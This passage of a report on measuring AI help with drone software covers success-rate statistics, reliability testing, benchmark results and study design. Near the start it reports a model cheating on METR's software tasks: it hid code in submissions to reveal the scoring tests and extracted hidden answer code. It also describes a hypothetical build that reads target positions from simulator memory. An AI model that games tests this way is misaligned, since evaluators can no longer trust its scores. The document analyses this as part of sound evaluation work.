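A pass shows skill only if the model had to do the task to pass. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same tools. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

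METR reports its results as a 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol depends almost entirely on how one scores the model's cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
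| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which can understate ability because a model that cheated might also have solved the task honestly. Excluding attempts that involved cheating overstates the ability of a model that cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve. In this case, it also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. METR treats none of the three values as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models.

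Similar shortcuts are possible in a drone simulator. A build might read the target's position from the simulator's memory instead of finding the target in the camera image. It would then pass every simulated test and fail on its first real flight. Researchers can catch some of these builds by reading the code and testing a few of them on a real drone. Their registered plan should also state how they will score any they catch.

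### Comparing two success rates

Suppose 20 teams with an AI model and 20 teams without one each make one build attempt. Twelve builds pass in the AI arm and six in the control arm. Researchers can express the difference with three measures from epidemiology. In these measures, "risk" means the probability of an event, which here is a successful build.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
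| Risk difference | 60% − 30% | 30 percentage points |
| Risk ratio | 60% / 30% | 2 |
| Odds ratio | (12/8) / (6/14) | 3.5 |

The risk difference is the most useful of these for judging harm because it can be converted into numbers of people. If 100 similar teams had access to the model, about 30 more of them would succeed. The figure doesn't apply to other groups, though. Among professional engineers who succeed 90 per cent of the time without AI, no model can raise the success rate by more than 10 percentage points.

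Risk ratios make small changes in rare events look large. A rise from 1 to 3 per cent triples the success rate but adds only two successes per 100 teams. If nobody in the control arm succeeds, which is quite likely in a small study of a hard task, the ratio is undefined.

Odds are the number of successes per failure, so 12 passes and 8 failures give odds of 1.5. Odds ratios are common in research papers because logistic regression, a standard statistical method, produces them. Success rates of 60% and 30% give an odds ratio of 3.5, which readers often take to mean that success is 3.5 times as likely, although it is only twice as likely. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio only when success is rare in both arms.

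With 20 attempts in each arm, chance alone could produce a large gap. The usual textbook formula for a confidence interval, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly in samples this small. For a model that passes ten attempts out of ten, it gives an interval from 100 to 100 per cent, as if the model could never fail. The Wilson interval avoids this. With *z* = 1.96, its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

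For ten passes out of ten, this gives 72 to 100 per cent. In the example, the AI arm's interval runs from 39 to 78 per cent and the control arm's from 15 to 52 per cent. A method devised by the statistician Robert Newcombe combines them into an interval for the risk difference. Its lower limit is the difference minus a margin, which depends on how far the AI arm's rate could fall and the control arm's could rise:

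30 − √((60 − 39)² + (52 − 30)²) ≈ −1 percentage point.

The same calculation in the other direction gives an upper limit of 54 points. Although the AI arm succeeded twice as often, the data are barely compatible with the model making no difference.

These intervals assume that the attempts are independent, which repeated attempts by one team are not. Scores also vary a lot between identical runs. Park and colleagues ran Gemini 3.7 Flash through the same 80 episodes three times with the same settings, and it succeeded in 46, 50 and 35 of them, a gap of 19 percentage points between the best and worst runs.

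### At least once and every time

Many reports give a success rate over several attempts, and its size depends heavily on the wording. If a model passes each attempt with probability *p*, the chance that it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*,

and the chance that it succeeds every time is *p*^*k*. With *p* = 0.6 and *k* = 5, the model succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99 per cent. It succeeds every time with probability 0.6⁵, or 8 per cent. A company that wants to advertise its model can quote 99 per cent and a critic can quote 8 per cent, and both will be right.

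The at-least-once rate matters for people who can easily try again and can tell a good build from a bad one. A hobbyist with a simulator can throw away four bad builds and keep the fifth. An attacker may also get several tries, though a failed one may have consequences. The every-time rate matters when nobody checks the builds, for example when a company sends the model's code straight to its customers' drones. Neither rate measures how reliably a finished build flies, because every attempt here produces a new build.

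Both formulas require *p* to be the success rate on a single task. Suppose a model always passes six tasks out of ten and always fails the other four. Its average success rate is 60 per cent, and however many times it tries, it succeeds at least once on 60 per cent of the tasks and every time on the same 60 per cent. Putting the average into the formulas would give 99 and 8 per cent instead of 60 for both. The right method is to calculate the rates for each task separately and then average them.

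Succeeding at least once is also easy when there are many attempts. A model that passes 7 per cent of the time has about an even chance of at least one pass in ten attempts. If an evaluator sees one pass in ten attempts, the Wilson interval for the success rate is 2 to 40 per cent.

The same effect appears when several drones attempt a task at once. Park and colleagues also had each model direct four simulated drones towards a particular car or sign among four look-alikes, and counted an episode as a success if at least one drone succeeded. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 80 per cent of episodes, although only 36 per cent of its individual drones did. If each drone had an independent 36 per cent chance, at least one of the four would succeed 83 per cent of the time. The two figures are close partly by luck, because the model sent the drones to different candidates and so their attempts were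 not independent.

### Chaining steps together

If a drone's mission in an office has five steps, each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time and failures are independent, the whole mission succeeds 0.9⁵ = 59 per cent of the time. A 90 per cent success rate for the mission would require each step to succeed about 98 per cent of the time. A model can therefore do well on each step and still fail the whole mission in about two attempts out of five.

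But failures are rarely independent. If the office is dark in one run out of ten and the darkness makes all five steps fail, the mission succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If each step still fails in one run out of ten but no two fail in the same run, it succeeds only 50 per cent of the time. The individual success rates are the same in both cases, so you can't tell from them which is closer to the truth.

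Errors that pass from one step to the next cause a bigger problem. Suppose a navigation program works 90 per cent of the time with a good map and 10 per cent of the time with a bad one. An evaluator who tests it only with a good map will report 90 per cent. If the drone has to make its own map and gets it right half the time, navigation succeeds in 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50 per cent of runs. Steps can also pass their own tests but fail when combined. If the map and the drone's estimate of its position are each off by 20 centimetres, the drone may hit a door frame that it would have cleared with only one of those errors.

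### Andon Labs' Drone-Bench

In Andon Labs' Drone-Bench, a small four-rotor drone has to find a particular person in an indoor office from a reference photo and follow them. The benchmark divides this mission into five subtasks, and the AI model writes the software for each.

| Subtask | What the software has to do |
|---|---|
| Reconstruct | Turn videos of the office into a 3D model and a flat map of obstacles |
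| Localize | Work out the drone's position on the map from its current camera view |
| Navigate | Plan a path between rooms and fly it, correcting for drift |
| Detect | Find the person in the drone's video |
| Follow | Keep the person in view at a steady distance as they move |

Andon Labs recreated each subtask in software so that models could attempt it many times without a real flight. Anthropic advised on the design, but Andon Labs ran the evaluations and has not given Anthropic access to the benchmark. This is a useful precaution because Anthropic's models were among those tested.

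For each subtask, the program that Andon Labs' staff wrote with coding agents sets the pass mark. The staff are AI experts but not full-time roboticists, and Anthropic describes their work as neither the least that people can do without help nor the most that people and AI can do together. Drone-Bench does not measure how much AI helps people, because no group worked without AI.

Andon Labs tested 15 models from three developers, from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models got further on every subtask. They were best at detecting and following a person and worst at reconstructing the office and locating the drone in it. Over ten runs, models reached the baseline at least once on four of the five subtasks, but even the best model, Fable 5, had an average score that reached it on only three. A model could also average exactly the baseline and fail half its runs, if five runs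 scored 120 per cent of the baseline and five scored 80.

Reconstruct was the only subtask where no model reached the baseline. The best partial-credit score was about 47 per cent of the baseline, but every model's success rate under the pass criterion was zero, so no model could pass all five subtasks.

By mid-2026, according to Anthropic, Fable 5's average performance was roughly level with the best single runs of earlier models at the beginning of the year. That six-month gap matters for planning a defence because the first success gives some warning before success becomes routine. But the length of the gap depends partly on how many times each model is run. To have an even chance of at least one pass, a model needs a success rate of about 7 per cent in ten runs, but only 0.7 per cent in 100 runs. If Andon Labs had run every model 100 times, the same models would probably have had their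 first successes earlier, and the gap would have looked longer.

It is also unclear what one attempt includes when the model tests its own work. In one run, Fable 5 built a rough copy of the environment for the Follow subtask and tried its program there before using up a submission. In another, it used the lines between the floor tiles to estimate the tilt of the drone's camera to within four degrees. A single run by such a model may include many private trials. Allowing these trials is a fair way to measure what the model can do, but it makes the success rate depend on how much time and computing power the evaluator allows.

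Andon Labs then tested Fable 5's software on the real drone. It detected and followed a person noticeably better than the baseline programs, but it could not get from one room to another. Errors in the reconstructed map carried over into localization and navigation, and the drone flew into a wall that the software had misidentified as a doorway. Fable 5 had passed the Navigate subtask in the simulated test, so its score there did not predict this failure.

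Anthropic calls reconstruction the missing piece and expects that once a model can do it, the whole mission will suddenly become feasible. GPT-6 Astra has since beaten the baseline on all five subtasks, according to Bloj's September report. Passing five separate tests doesn't show that a model can complete a whole flight, because on a real flight each program has to work with the previous program's output. Andon Labs also tested only slow flight in one office, not flight outdoors among crowds.

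### What the model has to work with

Holder's DroneBench covers more basic parts of flight software. Besides the controller and the arrow-reading task, it tests whether a model can work out how to control an unknown system and estimate a drone's position from infrequent sensor readings. Claude's success rate on these tasks rose from about 20 to 60 per cent over three months in early 2026. Holder had solved all four himself, mostly in an hour or two each, and expected a pass rate closer to 80 per cent based on the trend in time horizons. He suspects that models' training data includes little professional drone code, because much of it is secret.

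Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the time, passed every task in Holder's DroneBench at least once. Holder concluded that it already had the necessary skills and lacked only consistency. This is reasonable for the tasks he ran several times. However, the arrow-reading task was so expensive that he ran it only once per model, and one pass in one run is compatible with a success rate from about 21 to 100 per cent. Each run also allowed the model 15 to 30 attempts within a time limit, so a successful run can include many failed attempts.

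The largest increase in any of these success rates came from giving the model more information. In *AeroGen*, Astu and Simmhan (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write programs for drone missions. With a plain request, it succeeded on 35 per cent of navigation tasks and on none of the missions that also required the drone to analyse sensor data, such as inspecting a power cable. When the researchers added a structured description of the available commands, the drone, its computers and its surroundings, leading models succeeded in all 25 runs of the analytical missions on the first attempt, without repairs. When the models were given the general programming rules but not the mission details, the success rate was 8 per cent.

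Astu and Simmhan describe their rates as valid only for the conditions they tested. This caution is justified because the 25 runs consist of five missions repeated five times, and a program that handles one farm survey will probably handle the same survey again. The Wilson interval would start at 87 per cent if the runs were independent, but counting each mission once gives five successes out of five and an interval that starts at 57 per cent.

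The jump from 0 to 100 per cent is still far too large to be chance, and it affects how to run an uplift study. A study may find almost no uplift if it gives the AI arm a bare chatbot, but a great deal if it gives them the same model with a ready-made description of the drone. People outside the study will use whatever is available, and once someone has published a good description, everyone else can copy it. The results of a study that tests only the bare chatbot can therefore go out of date while the model is still in use.

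## Reliability over repeated sorties

Suppose two AI models each write ten builds of the same drone software, and testers fly every build ten times. Five of the first model's builds succeed on every sortie and the other five always fail. Each of the second model's builds succeeds on about half its sorties. Both models' builds succeed on about 50 of 100 sorties, but the first model is more useful. Its user can discard the bad builds after one flight each and keep a drone that works every time, while asking the second model for more builds won't produce a dependable drone.

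Testers can tell these cases apart only if they fly several builds several times each. One flight per build would give about five successes in ten for either model. A hundred flights of a single build would measure that build's reliability precisely but would not show whether the next build is any better.

A model that writes flight software introduces randomness once, when it writes the code. The code then usually stays the same, and later sorties differ because the battery is weaker, the light has changed slightly or the drone took off a few centimetres further left. A model that steers the drone directly can also make different decisions on each flight.

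### Models that succeed only sometimes

Most research on inconsistent AI models concerns agents, models that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each model five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Even with the models' adjustable randomness set to zero where possible, they often failed tasks they had solved on another try.

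Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from ability. They calculate (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and average the results. A task that a model passes five times out of five scores 1, four out of five scores 0.36, and three out of five scores 0.04. Zero out of five also scores 1, because the outcome is the same every time. A drone study can't use this measure alone, since a drone that crashed on every sortie would get a perfect score.

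The models' overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, although their accuracy rose quickly. Overall reliability here is an average of consistency, robustness to small changes in the task, and how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. It improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can solve a task in more ways and don't always use the same one.

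None of these tasks involved a robot, and the researchers used only one software set-up for each group of tasks, so the results are weak evidence about drones. On the general tasks, newer models had not become noticeably better at telling their own successes from their failures. If that held for flight software, a hobbyist with five builds from such a model could not rely on it to choose which one to fly, and would have to test them all. Drone-Bench gives some reason to expect large differences between builds, since the leading models' best runs were well ahead of their average runs.

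Rabanser and colleagues also argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work, but unacceptable on its own. A drone project involves both situations. People can catch the model's mistakes while they are building the drone, so an unreliable model mostly slows them down, but nobody is there to catch mistakes once the drone is flying by itself.

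### Failures per sortie and per hour

Engineers measure a drone's reliability in several ways, including mission reliability, which is its reliability per sortie. Testers estimate this by dividing the number of successful sorties by the total number of sorties. A drone that loses its target and then lands safely has failed its mission, even though nothing broke.

Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the total operating time divided by the number of failures. A drone that fails five times in 50 flight hours has an MTBF of 10 hours. If a failure is equally likely at every moment, the chance of flying for *t* hours without one is

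e^(−*t*/MTBF),

which for a 20-minute sortie is about 97 per cent. But drones probably fail more often at take-off, in doorways and on landing than in open space. If so, a flight half as long is not half as risky, and the formula will mislead anyone who uses it to compare short missions with long ones.

During tests, a safety pilot often takes over just before the drone hits something. These flights may not be recorded as failures, so testers also count interventions per flight hour. This rate depends on the pilot as well as the drone, because a nervous pilot will take over more often. Researchers comparing two study arms should therefore write down in advance when the pilot may intervene, and use pilots who don't know which arm built the drone.

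Mean time between failures (MTBF) and the intervention rate suit a reusable drone, such as one that inspects the same warehouse every night. Its owner needs to know how often it will need repairs and how many drones one employee can supervise. Mission reliability suits a drone that flies only once, such as one sent into a burning building and not expected to return. Because that drone has no time between failures, testers have to fly many copies of it, and the result includes differences between the copies, such as a badly mounted camera. In a study of AI help, mission reliability is usually the better choice for both kinds of drone because it also counts failures of the task, such as following the wrong person, when the drone itself flies perfectly.

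### How many flawless flights are enough?

Suppose a drone's mission reliability is *R* and its sorties are independent. The chance that it completes *n* sorties in a row is *R*ⁿ. If this chance is small, an unbroken run is evidence that the true reliability is higher than *R*. To show a reliability of at least *R* with confidence *C*, testers need a run long enough that *R*ⁿ is no greater than 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms gives

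*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*),

rounded up to a whole number. For 80 per cent reliability at 80 per cent confidence, this is ln(0.2) / ln(0.8) = 7.2, so the drone must fly 8 sorties without a failure. Statisticians call this a zero-failure test.

| Reliability to show | Confidence | Flawless sorties | Chance that a build with half that failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 8 | 43% |
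| 90% | 90% | 22 | 32% |
| 95% | 95% | 59 | 22% |
| 99% | 95% | 299 | 22% |

At 20 minutes per sortie, the last row takes about 100 hours of flying, and a single failure ends the test. The last column shows the drawback of allowing no failures. A build with 90 per cent reliability is better than the 80 per cent in the first row, but it will fail the eight-sortie test more often than not. Failing a zero-failure test is therefore poor evidence that a drone is unreliable.

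The formula can also be used backwards, to find a lower limit on reliability from a perfect record. After ten successes in ten flights, the lower limit at 95 per cent confidence is 0.05^(1/10), or about 74 per cent. A perfect record over ten flights is thus compatible with a drone that fails on one sortie in four. The "95 per cent" means that a drone with a reliability of 74 per cent or less would produce such a record at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that this drone is more reliable than that.

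For 20 successes in 20 flights, the formula above gives a lower limit of 86 per cent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, gives 83.2 per cent because it uses a two-sided interval, which allows for errors in both directions.

Testers must choose the number of flights in advance, because a team that keeps flying until it gets eight successes in a row will eventually get them. A drone that succeeds on 70 per cent of sorties would take about 55 sorties on average to do so, and reporting only the last eight would make it look much more reliable than it is.

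The same reasoning applies to flight hours. If a drone flies for *T* hours without a failure, its MTBF is at least about *T*/3 at 95 per cent confidence, so ten hours without a failure show only that the MTBF is at least about 3.3 hours. Rabanser and colleagues mention that American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate through flight tests alone would take about three billion hours without such an error.

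### Repetition rules in drone standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops tests for the robots that firefighters, bomb squads and soldiers use. Some of these tests become official ASTM International standards. For small drones, one of NIST's example metrics is ten continuous repetitions of a task. A fault is a failure that prevents the drone from completing them, such as a vehicle that gets stuck and needs maintenance or a software problem at the operator's controls. Testers record every failure to spot recurring faults. Ten flawless repetitions show a reliability of about 85 per cent at 80 per cent confidence, if the repetitions are independent.

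A form for ground robots in NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2021) also allows for faults. To show 80 per cent reliability with 80 per cent confidence, a robot needs at least 10 repetitions with no faults, 20 with one fault or 30 with three. If anyone touches the robot or helps the operator by sight or sound, that counts as a fault and the repetition earns no points. A drone study could treat hints and rescues the same way.

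NIST's numbers are higher than a test of fixed length needs, since the exact minimums for zero, one and three faults are 8, 14 and 27 repetitions. But the higher numbers help when testers decide as they go along whether to continue. For example, they might stop after 10 repetitions if there were no faults, go on to 20 if there was one, and go on to 30 if there were more. A robot with exactly 80 per cent reliability would pass this procedure about 19.5 per cent of the time, just under the 20 per cent that the confidence level allows. With the exact minimums, it would pass more than 25 per cent of the time. Good robots are also more likely to pass this procedure than a zero-failure test. One with 90 per cent reliability would pass about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for the eight-sortie test, although it would often have to do more repetitions.

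The drone standards measure reliability but don't set a pass mark. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Aerial Response Robot Capabilities* (2025) covers landing and take-off, for example on uneven ground or near obstacles, and lets each group of users set its own threshold. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Aerial Response Robot Endurance* (2024) measures how long a drone can keep flying and its reliability during that time. A flexible threshold makes sense for a fire brigade buying equipment, but an uplift study needs to state its threshold in its registered plan. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposal for testing AI agents, likewise calls for setting minimum acceptable results before the runs begin.

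ASTM wrote both standards for drones that a remote pilot mostly controls, though testers can also use them to evaluate autonomous behaviour. When a pilot is flying, a low score may be due to the pilot rather than the drone. In the drone tests described in NIST's *Emergency Response Robots Project Report* (2021), a pilot lines up the drone's camera with targets inside buckets 20 times, earning five points for each full alignment and one for each partial alignment. A total of 80 points could come from 16 full alignments and four misses, or from 15 full alignments and five partial ones. A study of reliability should therefore report misses separately from the total.

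### Repairs between flights

Few teams fly a new drone ten times without a crash, and after a crash they normally repair the drone and change the code. Engineers call the resulting improvement reliability growth. *Reliability Growth and Repairable System Analysis Reference*, a manual from the software company ReliaSoft, describes the process as "Test-Analyze-Fix", in which testing reveals a weakness and engineers correct it before full-scale production.

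Flights used to find and fix a drone's faults can't also be used to measure the reliability of the repaired version. Suppose a drone fails on sorties 3, 7 and 15, its team repairs it after each failure, and it then succeeds on sorties 16 to 25. It has succeeded on 22 of 25 sorties, or 88 per cent, but the first 15 were flown by earlier versions. The current version has succeeded on all ten of its sorties, which is only enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that its success rate is at least 74 per cent. Its true rate may well be above 88 per cent, since the team has removed three faults, but it could also be lower if the last repair introduced a fault that hasn't shown up yet.

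Statisticians have models that use the earlier flights as well. In the Crow–AMSAA model, which the US Army developed, the expected number of failures after *N* sorties is λ*N*^β. If β is below 1, failures are becoming rarer. For *k* failures on sorties *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on, the usual estimate of β is *k* divided by the sum of ln(*N*/*n*ᵢ). In the example this is

3 / (ln(25/3) + ln(25/7) + ln(25/15)) = 0.77.

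The estimated failure rate at the end of the test is β*k*/*N* = 0.77 × 3/25, or about 9 per cent per sortie, which suggests a current reliability of 91 per cent. With only three failures, though, the 95 per cent interval for β runs from about 0.2 to 1.9, so the drone might be improving very quickly or getting worse.

These models also assume that test conditions stay the same. The National Academies point out that conditions often change in American defence testing, and they would probably change in a drone project too. A team that moves from an empty hall to a furnished office may see more failures even as its software improves, and a team that avoids the corridor where its drone crashed will see fewer without having fixed anything.

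The safest approach is to divide the flights into two periods. During the growth period, teams may repair and change the drone freely. They then freeze the build, and testers fly it a fixed number of times. If anyone changes the code after that, the count restarts from zero. The required reliability must also be low enough to check with the number of flights testers can make. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a report on American defence systems, recommends requirements that are achievable, measurable and testable. Almost no small study can test a requirement of 99 per cent, because doing so takes 299 flawless sorties.

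Large organisations with ample budgets also skip this step, and an amateur in a hurry is unlikely to be more careful. Fries, Cherry and colleagues (2015), in *Summary of the National Research Council Report on "Reliability Growth"*, write that defence systems often enter service before anyone has shown that they are reliable enough, because of pressure to deploy new technology. Half of the 52 major systems that the Pentagon's testing office reported on between 2006 and 2011 fell short on reliability.

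AI may help reliability most during the growth period, because a model can read a flight log and suggest why the drone crashed. Suppose each sortie takes 15 minutes including preparation, and a team needs two hours to find and fix a fault without AI but half an hour with it. If the drone fails on 40 per cent of sorties, the team sees a failure every 2.5 sorties on average, so one round of flying and fixing takes about 2 hours 38 minutes without AI and 1 hour 8 minutes with it. If the drone fails on only 5 per cent of sorties, the team needs five hours of sorties on average to see a failure, so a round takes 7 hours without AI and 5.5 hours with it. AI still saves an hour and a half per round, but teams with and without it now improve at much closer speeds. AI help in diagnosing crashes would therefore matter most for unreliable drones, unless the model can also find faults before they cause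 a crash.

Researchers can measure this directly by recording how long each repair takes and whether the same fault comes back, since a fast repair is of little use if it doesn't last. The number of sorties between failures would show whether the repairs are making the drone more reliable, and test flights of the frozen build would show how reliable it ended up.

### Sorties from the same build

If ten teams each fly their drone 30 times, the study has 300 sorties but only ten builds. Flights of the same build share its bugs, its camera and its programmers' judgement. Statisticians call such data nested, because sorties belong to builds and builds belong to teams. *Physical AI* lists other reasons robot trials may be correlated, including a shared set-up, a shared operator and continuous operation.

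The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variation in sortie results that comes from differences between teams. It is 0 when the result of one sortie doesn't help predict the results of the team's other sorties, and 1 when every build either always works or never does. If half the teams had builds that succeeded on 95 per cent of sorties and the other half had builds that succeeded on 25 per cent, ρ would be about 0.5.

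With *m* sorties per team, the effective sample size is the number of sorties divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For ten teams with 30 sorties each and a correlation of 0.5, this is

300 / (1 + 29 × 0.5) = 300 / 15.5 ≈ 19.

The 300 flights carry about as much information as 19 independent flights. Doubling the sorties per team to 60 would raise that number only to about 20, while doubling the number of teams would raise it to 39.

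This correction is necessary for a claim about teams, such as "people with this model build more reliable drones", but not for a claim about one particular drone. Thirty flights of one build are thirty independent tests of that build, unless something else links them, such as a battery that is running down.

The correction greatly changes the result of the hypothetical twelve-team study from the beginning of the report, in which the control arm led by 20 percentage points. If all 240 sorties were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance in about one study in a thousand, and the 95 per cent interval for the control arm's lead would run from 8 to 32 points. With a correlation of 0.5, the interval would run from a 58-point lead for the control arm to an 18-point lead for the AI arm, and a gap of at least 20 points would arise by chance in almost one study in three.

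The simplest correct analysis is to calculate one success rate per team and compare the teams. It looks less impressive than an analysis of 240 flights, but it avoids counting each flight as a separate participant.

### How many teams a study needs

The statistical power of a study is the chance that it will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. Suppose 40 per cent of control teams and 70 per cent of AI teams would produce a drone that passes, and each team gives one result. The usual formula for the number of teams per arm is

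*n* = (1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates and *p̄* is their average. The number 1.96 corresponds to a significance threshold of 5 per cent and 0.84 to a power of 80 per cent. With rates of 0.4 and 0.7, the result is 42 teams per arm. The threshold of 0.5 per cent that Kelly and colleagues recommend for new claims would raise it to 72.

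Two arms of 42 four-person teams would require 336 people. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, enough for about 14 such teams per arm. Letting people work alone would produce more builds from the same number of participants, but the study would then measure how much AI helps individuals, and many real projects involve several people.

Flying each build more than once reduces the number of teams a study needs, but with diminishing returns. If the success rates are per sortie and the correlation within teams is 0.5, five sorties per build lower the requirement from 42 teams per arm to about 26. Thirty sorties lower it to about 22, and no number of sorties can lower it below 21. A study with a fixed budget should therefore fly each build a few times and spend the rest on more teams, unless it also needs to certify individual drones.

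A study that is too small can still produce a significant result, but it will exaggerate the effect. With six teams per arm and one result per team, a standard significance test (Fisher's exact test) gives a positive result only if the arms differ by at least five teams. That is a difference of at least 83 percentage points, almost three times the true difference of 30. Most studies of this size would find no significant difference, so the published results would be especially misleading if only the positive ones were published.

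Robot researchers routinely work with small samples. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a study in which language models helped to train robots, uses ten independent attempts per task. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 17 to 69 per cent for a success rate of 40 per cent, and from 40 to 89 per cent for a success rate of 70 per cent. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), a guide to good practice, compares two control programs on a pancake task, one of which succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and the other in 11 of 17. Assuming beforehand that every success rate was equally likely, the researchers calculated an 11 per cent chance that the program with the lower score was the better one. That result can help someone choose between the two programs, but it is too weak to support a claim about AI in general.

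Many robot studies don't report even this much. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, the RoboArena project ran hundreds of comparisons across seven institutions but published neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials for each program. Another benchmark, The Colosseum, had hundreds of test sets but trained and evaluated each baseline program only once. Hundreds of trials of a single trained program don't measure how much results vary between training runs, just as 300 sorties from one team don't measure how much results vary between teams.

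Sequential tests can reduce the number of flights needed. Researchers check the results as they come in and stop once the evidence is strong enough, under rules that keep the risk of error fixed. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test that compares robot programs in 10 to 50 trials and needs up to 32 per cent fewer trials than other methods with the same statistical power. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to scores more detailed than pass or fail. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that such scores required about 45 per cent fewer trials, and that in one case 18 graded trials established a difference that would have taken 80 pass-or-fail trials. However, partial credit tends to overstate the potential for harm.

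Simulated flights can also reduce the number of real flights needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a method that pairs real trials with simulated ones and corrects the simulator's errors. It saves up to a quarter of the real trials if real and simulated results are closely correlated, and none if they are unrelated. All of these methods reduce the number of real flights, which is useful when crashes are expensive, but they do much less to address the shortage of teams.

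*Physical AI* recommends testing at more sites, or under more conditions, when most of the variation in results comes from the site or conditions rather than the build. For example, if a drone works in nine offices but fails in a tenth because the walls are glass, another hundred flights in the first office will not reveal the problem.

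## Performance in wind, clutter and poor visibility

A drone's success rate applies only to the conditions it was tested in. Two drones with the same success rate in a calm hall may have very different rates outdoors. In Project Fetch, a detector that had worked in testing could not find a green ball on green artificial grass.

A success rate averaged over mixed weather doesn't show how a drone performs in each condition. Suppose a drone makes half its test flights in calm air and half in wind, and succeeds on 60 per cent overall. It might succeed 60 per cent of the time in both, or always in calm air and only 20 per cent of the time in wind. Someone who can wait for a calm day would much prefer the drone that always succeeds in calm air.

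### Severity curves

To measure robustness, testers choose a condition, such as wind speed, and set several levels of severity. They fly the same build repeatedly at each level, without changing it between flights, and plot its success rate against severity. In this hypothetical example, they test two builds at four wind speeds.

| Wind speed | 0 m/s | 4 m/s | 8 m/s | 12 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
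| Build A succeeds | 95% | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| Build B succeeds | 95% | 60% | 20% | 5% |
| How often this wind occurs | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

The builds succeed equally often in calm air, but at 8 m/s (about 29 km/h) build A succeeds three times as often. A curve like this contains the most information, and testers can add two numbers to summarise it.

One measure is the severity of conditions at which the success rate falls to 50 per cent. Between 8 and 12 m/s, build A's success rate falls by 10 percentage points for each extra metre per second of wind, so it reaches 50 per cent at about 9 m/s. Build B's success rate reaches 50 per cent at about 5 m/s. METR's time horizon is the same kind of measure, with task length in place of wind speed.

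The other is an average weighted by how often each level occurs:

A: 0.4 × 95 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 79 per cent

B: 0.4 × 95 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 5 = 60.5 per cent.

If the original test site was calm, these averages also give *k*, the share of its reliability that a build keeps elsewhere, which is a factor in the formula for harm potential. For build A, *k* is 79/95, or 0.83, and for build B it is 0.64.

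The two summary numbers can rank builds differently. A build that succeeds 70 per cent of the time in winds up to 8 m/s and 10 per cent of the time at 12 m/s would fall to 50 per cent at about 9.3 m/s, a slightly higher wind speed than for build A. But its weighted average would be only 64 per cent, because it fails 30 per cent of the time even in calm air.

The weights depend on who is flying and where. On a windy coast, where the four levels might occur 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of the time, build A would average 53.5 per cent and build B 29.5 per cent. Both would average 95 per cent for a hobbyist who flies only in calm air, but a rescue team can't choose its weather. Researchers should register their weights in advance and publish the whole curve, so that readers can apply weights for other users.

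Differences between builds usually show most clearly at the levels in the middle of the curve. With 20 flights per build at 8 m/s, testers would expect 12 successes for build A and 4 for build B, a difference of 40 percentage points with a 95 per cent interval of about 10 to 62. At 12 m/s they would expect 4 successes for A and 1 for B, a gap that could easily be due to chance. If every level is too easy or too hard, the curves will overlap even if the builds differ, so a few trial flights to find the right levels are worth the time.

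An uplift study with two arms of ten teams would have 400 flights if each team flew five sorties at each of four levels. Researchers can compare the teams' weighted averages.

Wind severity is also hard to set. In *SwordRiding* (2025), a drone flew past a fan whose wind measured 6.53 m/s at a distance of 10 centimetres but only 1.77 m/s at 3 metres. A fan's power setting is therefore a poor guide to the wind that reaches the drone. Outdoors, testers can't set the wind level at all. Some flights in *RAPTOR* (2025) were in a wind of about 7 m/s with gusts of up to 10 m/s. The best that testers can do is record the wind during each flight and sort the flights into levels afterwards.

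### Flying in wind

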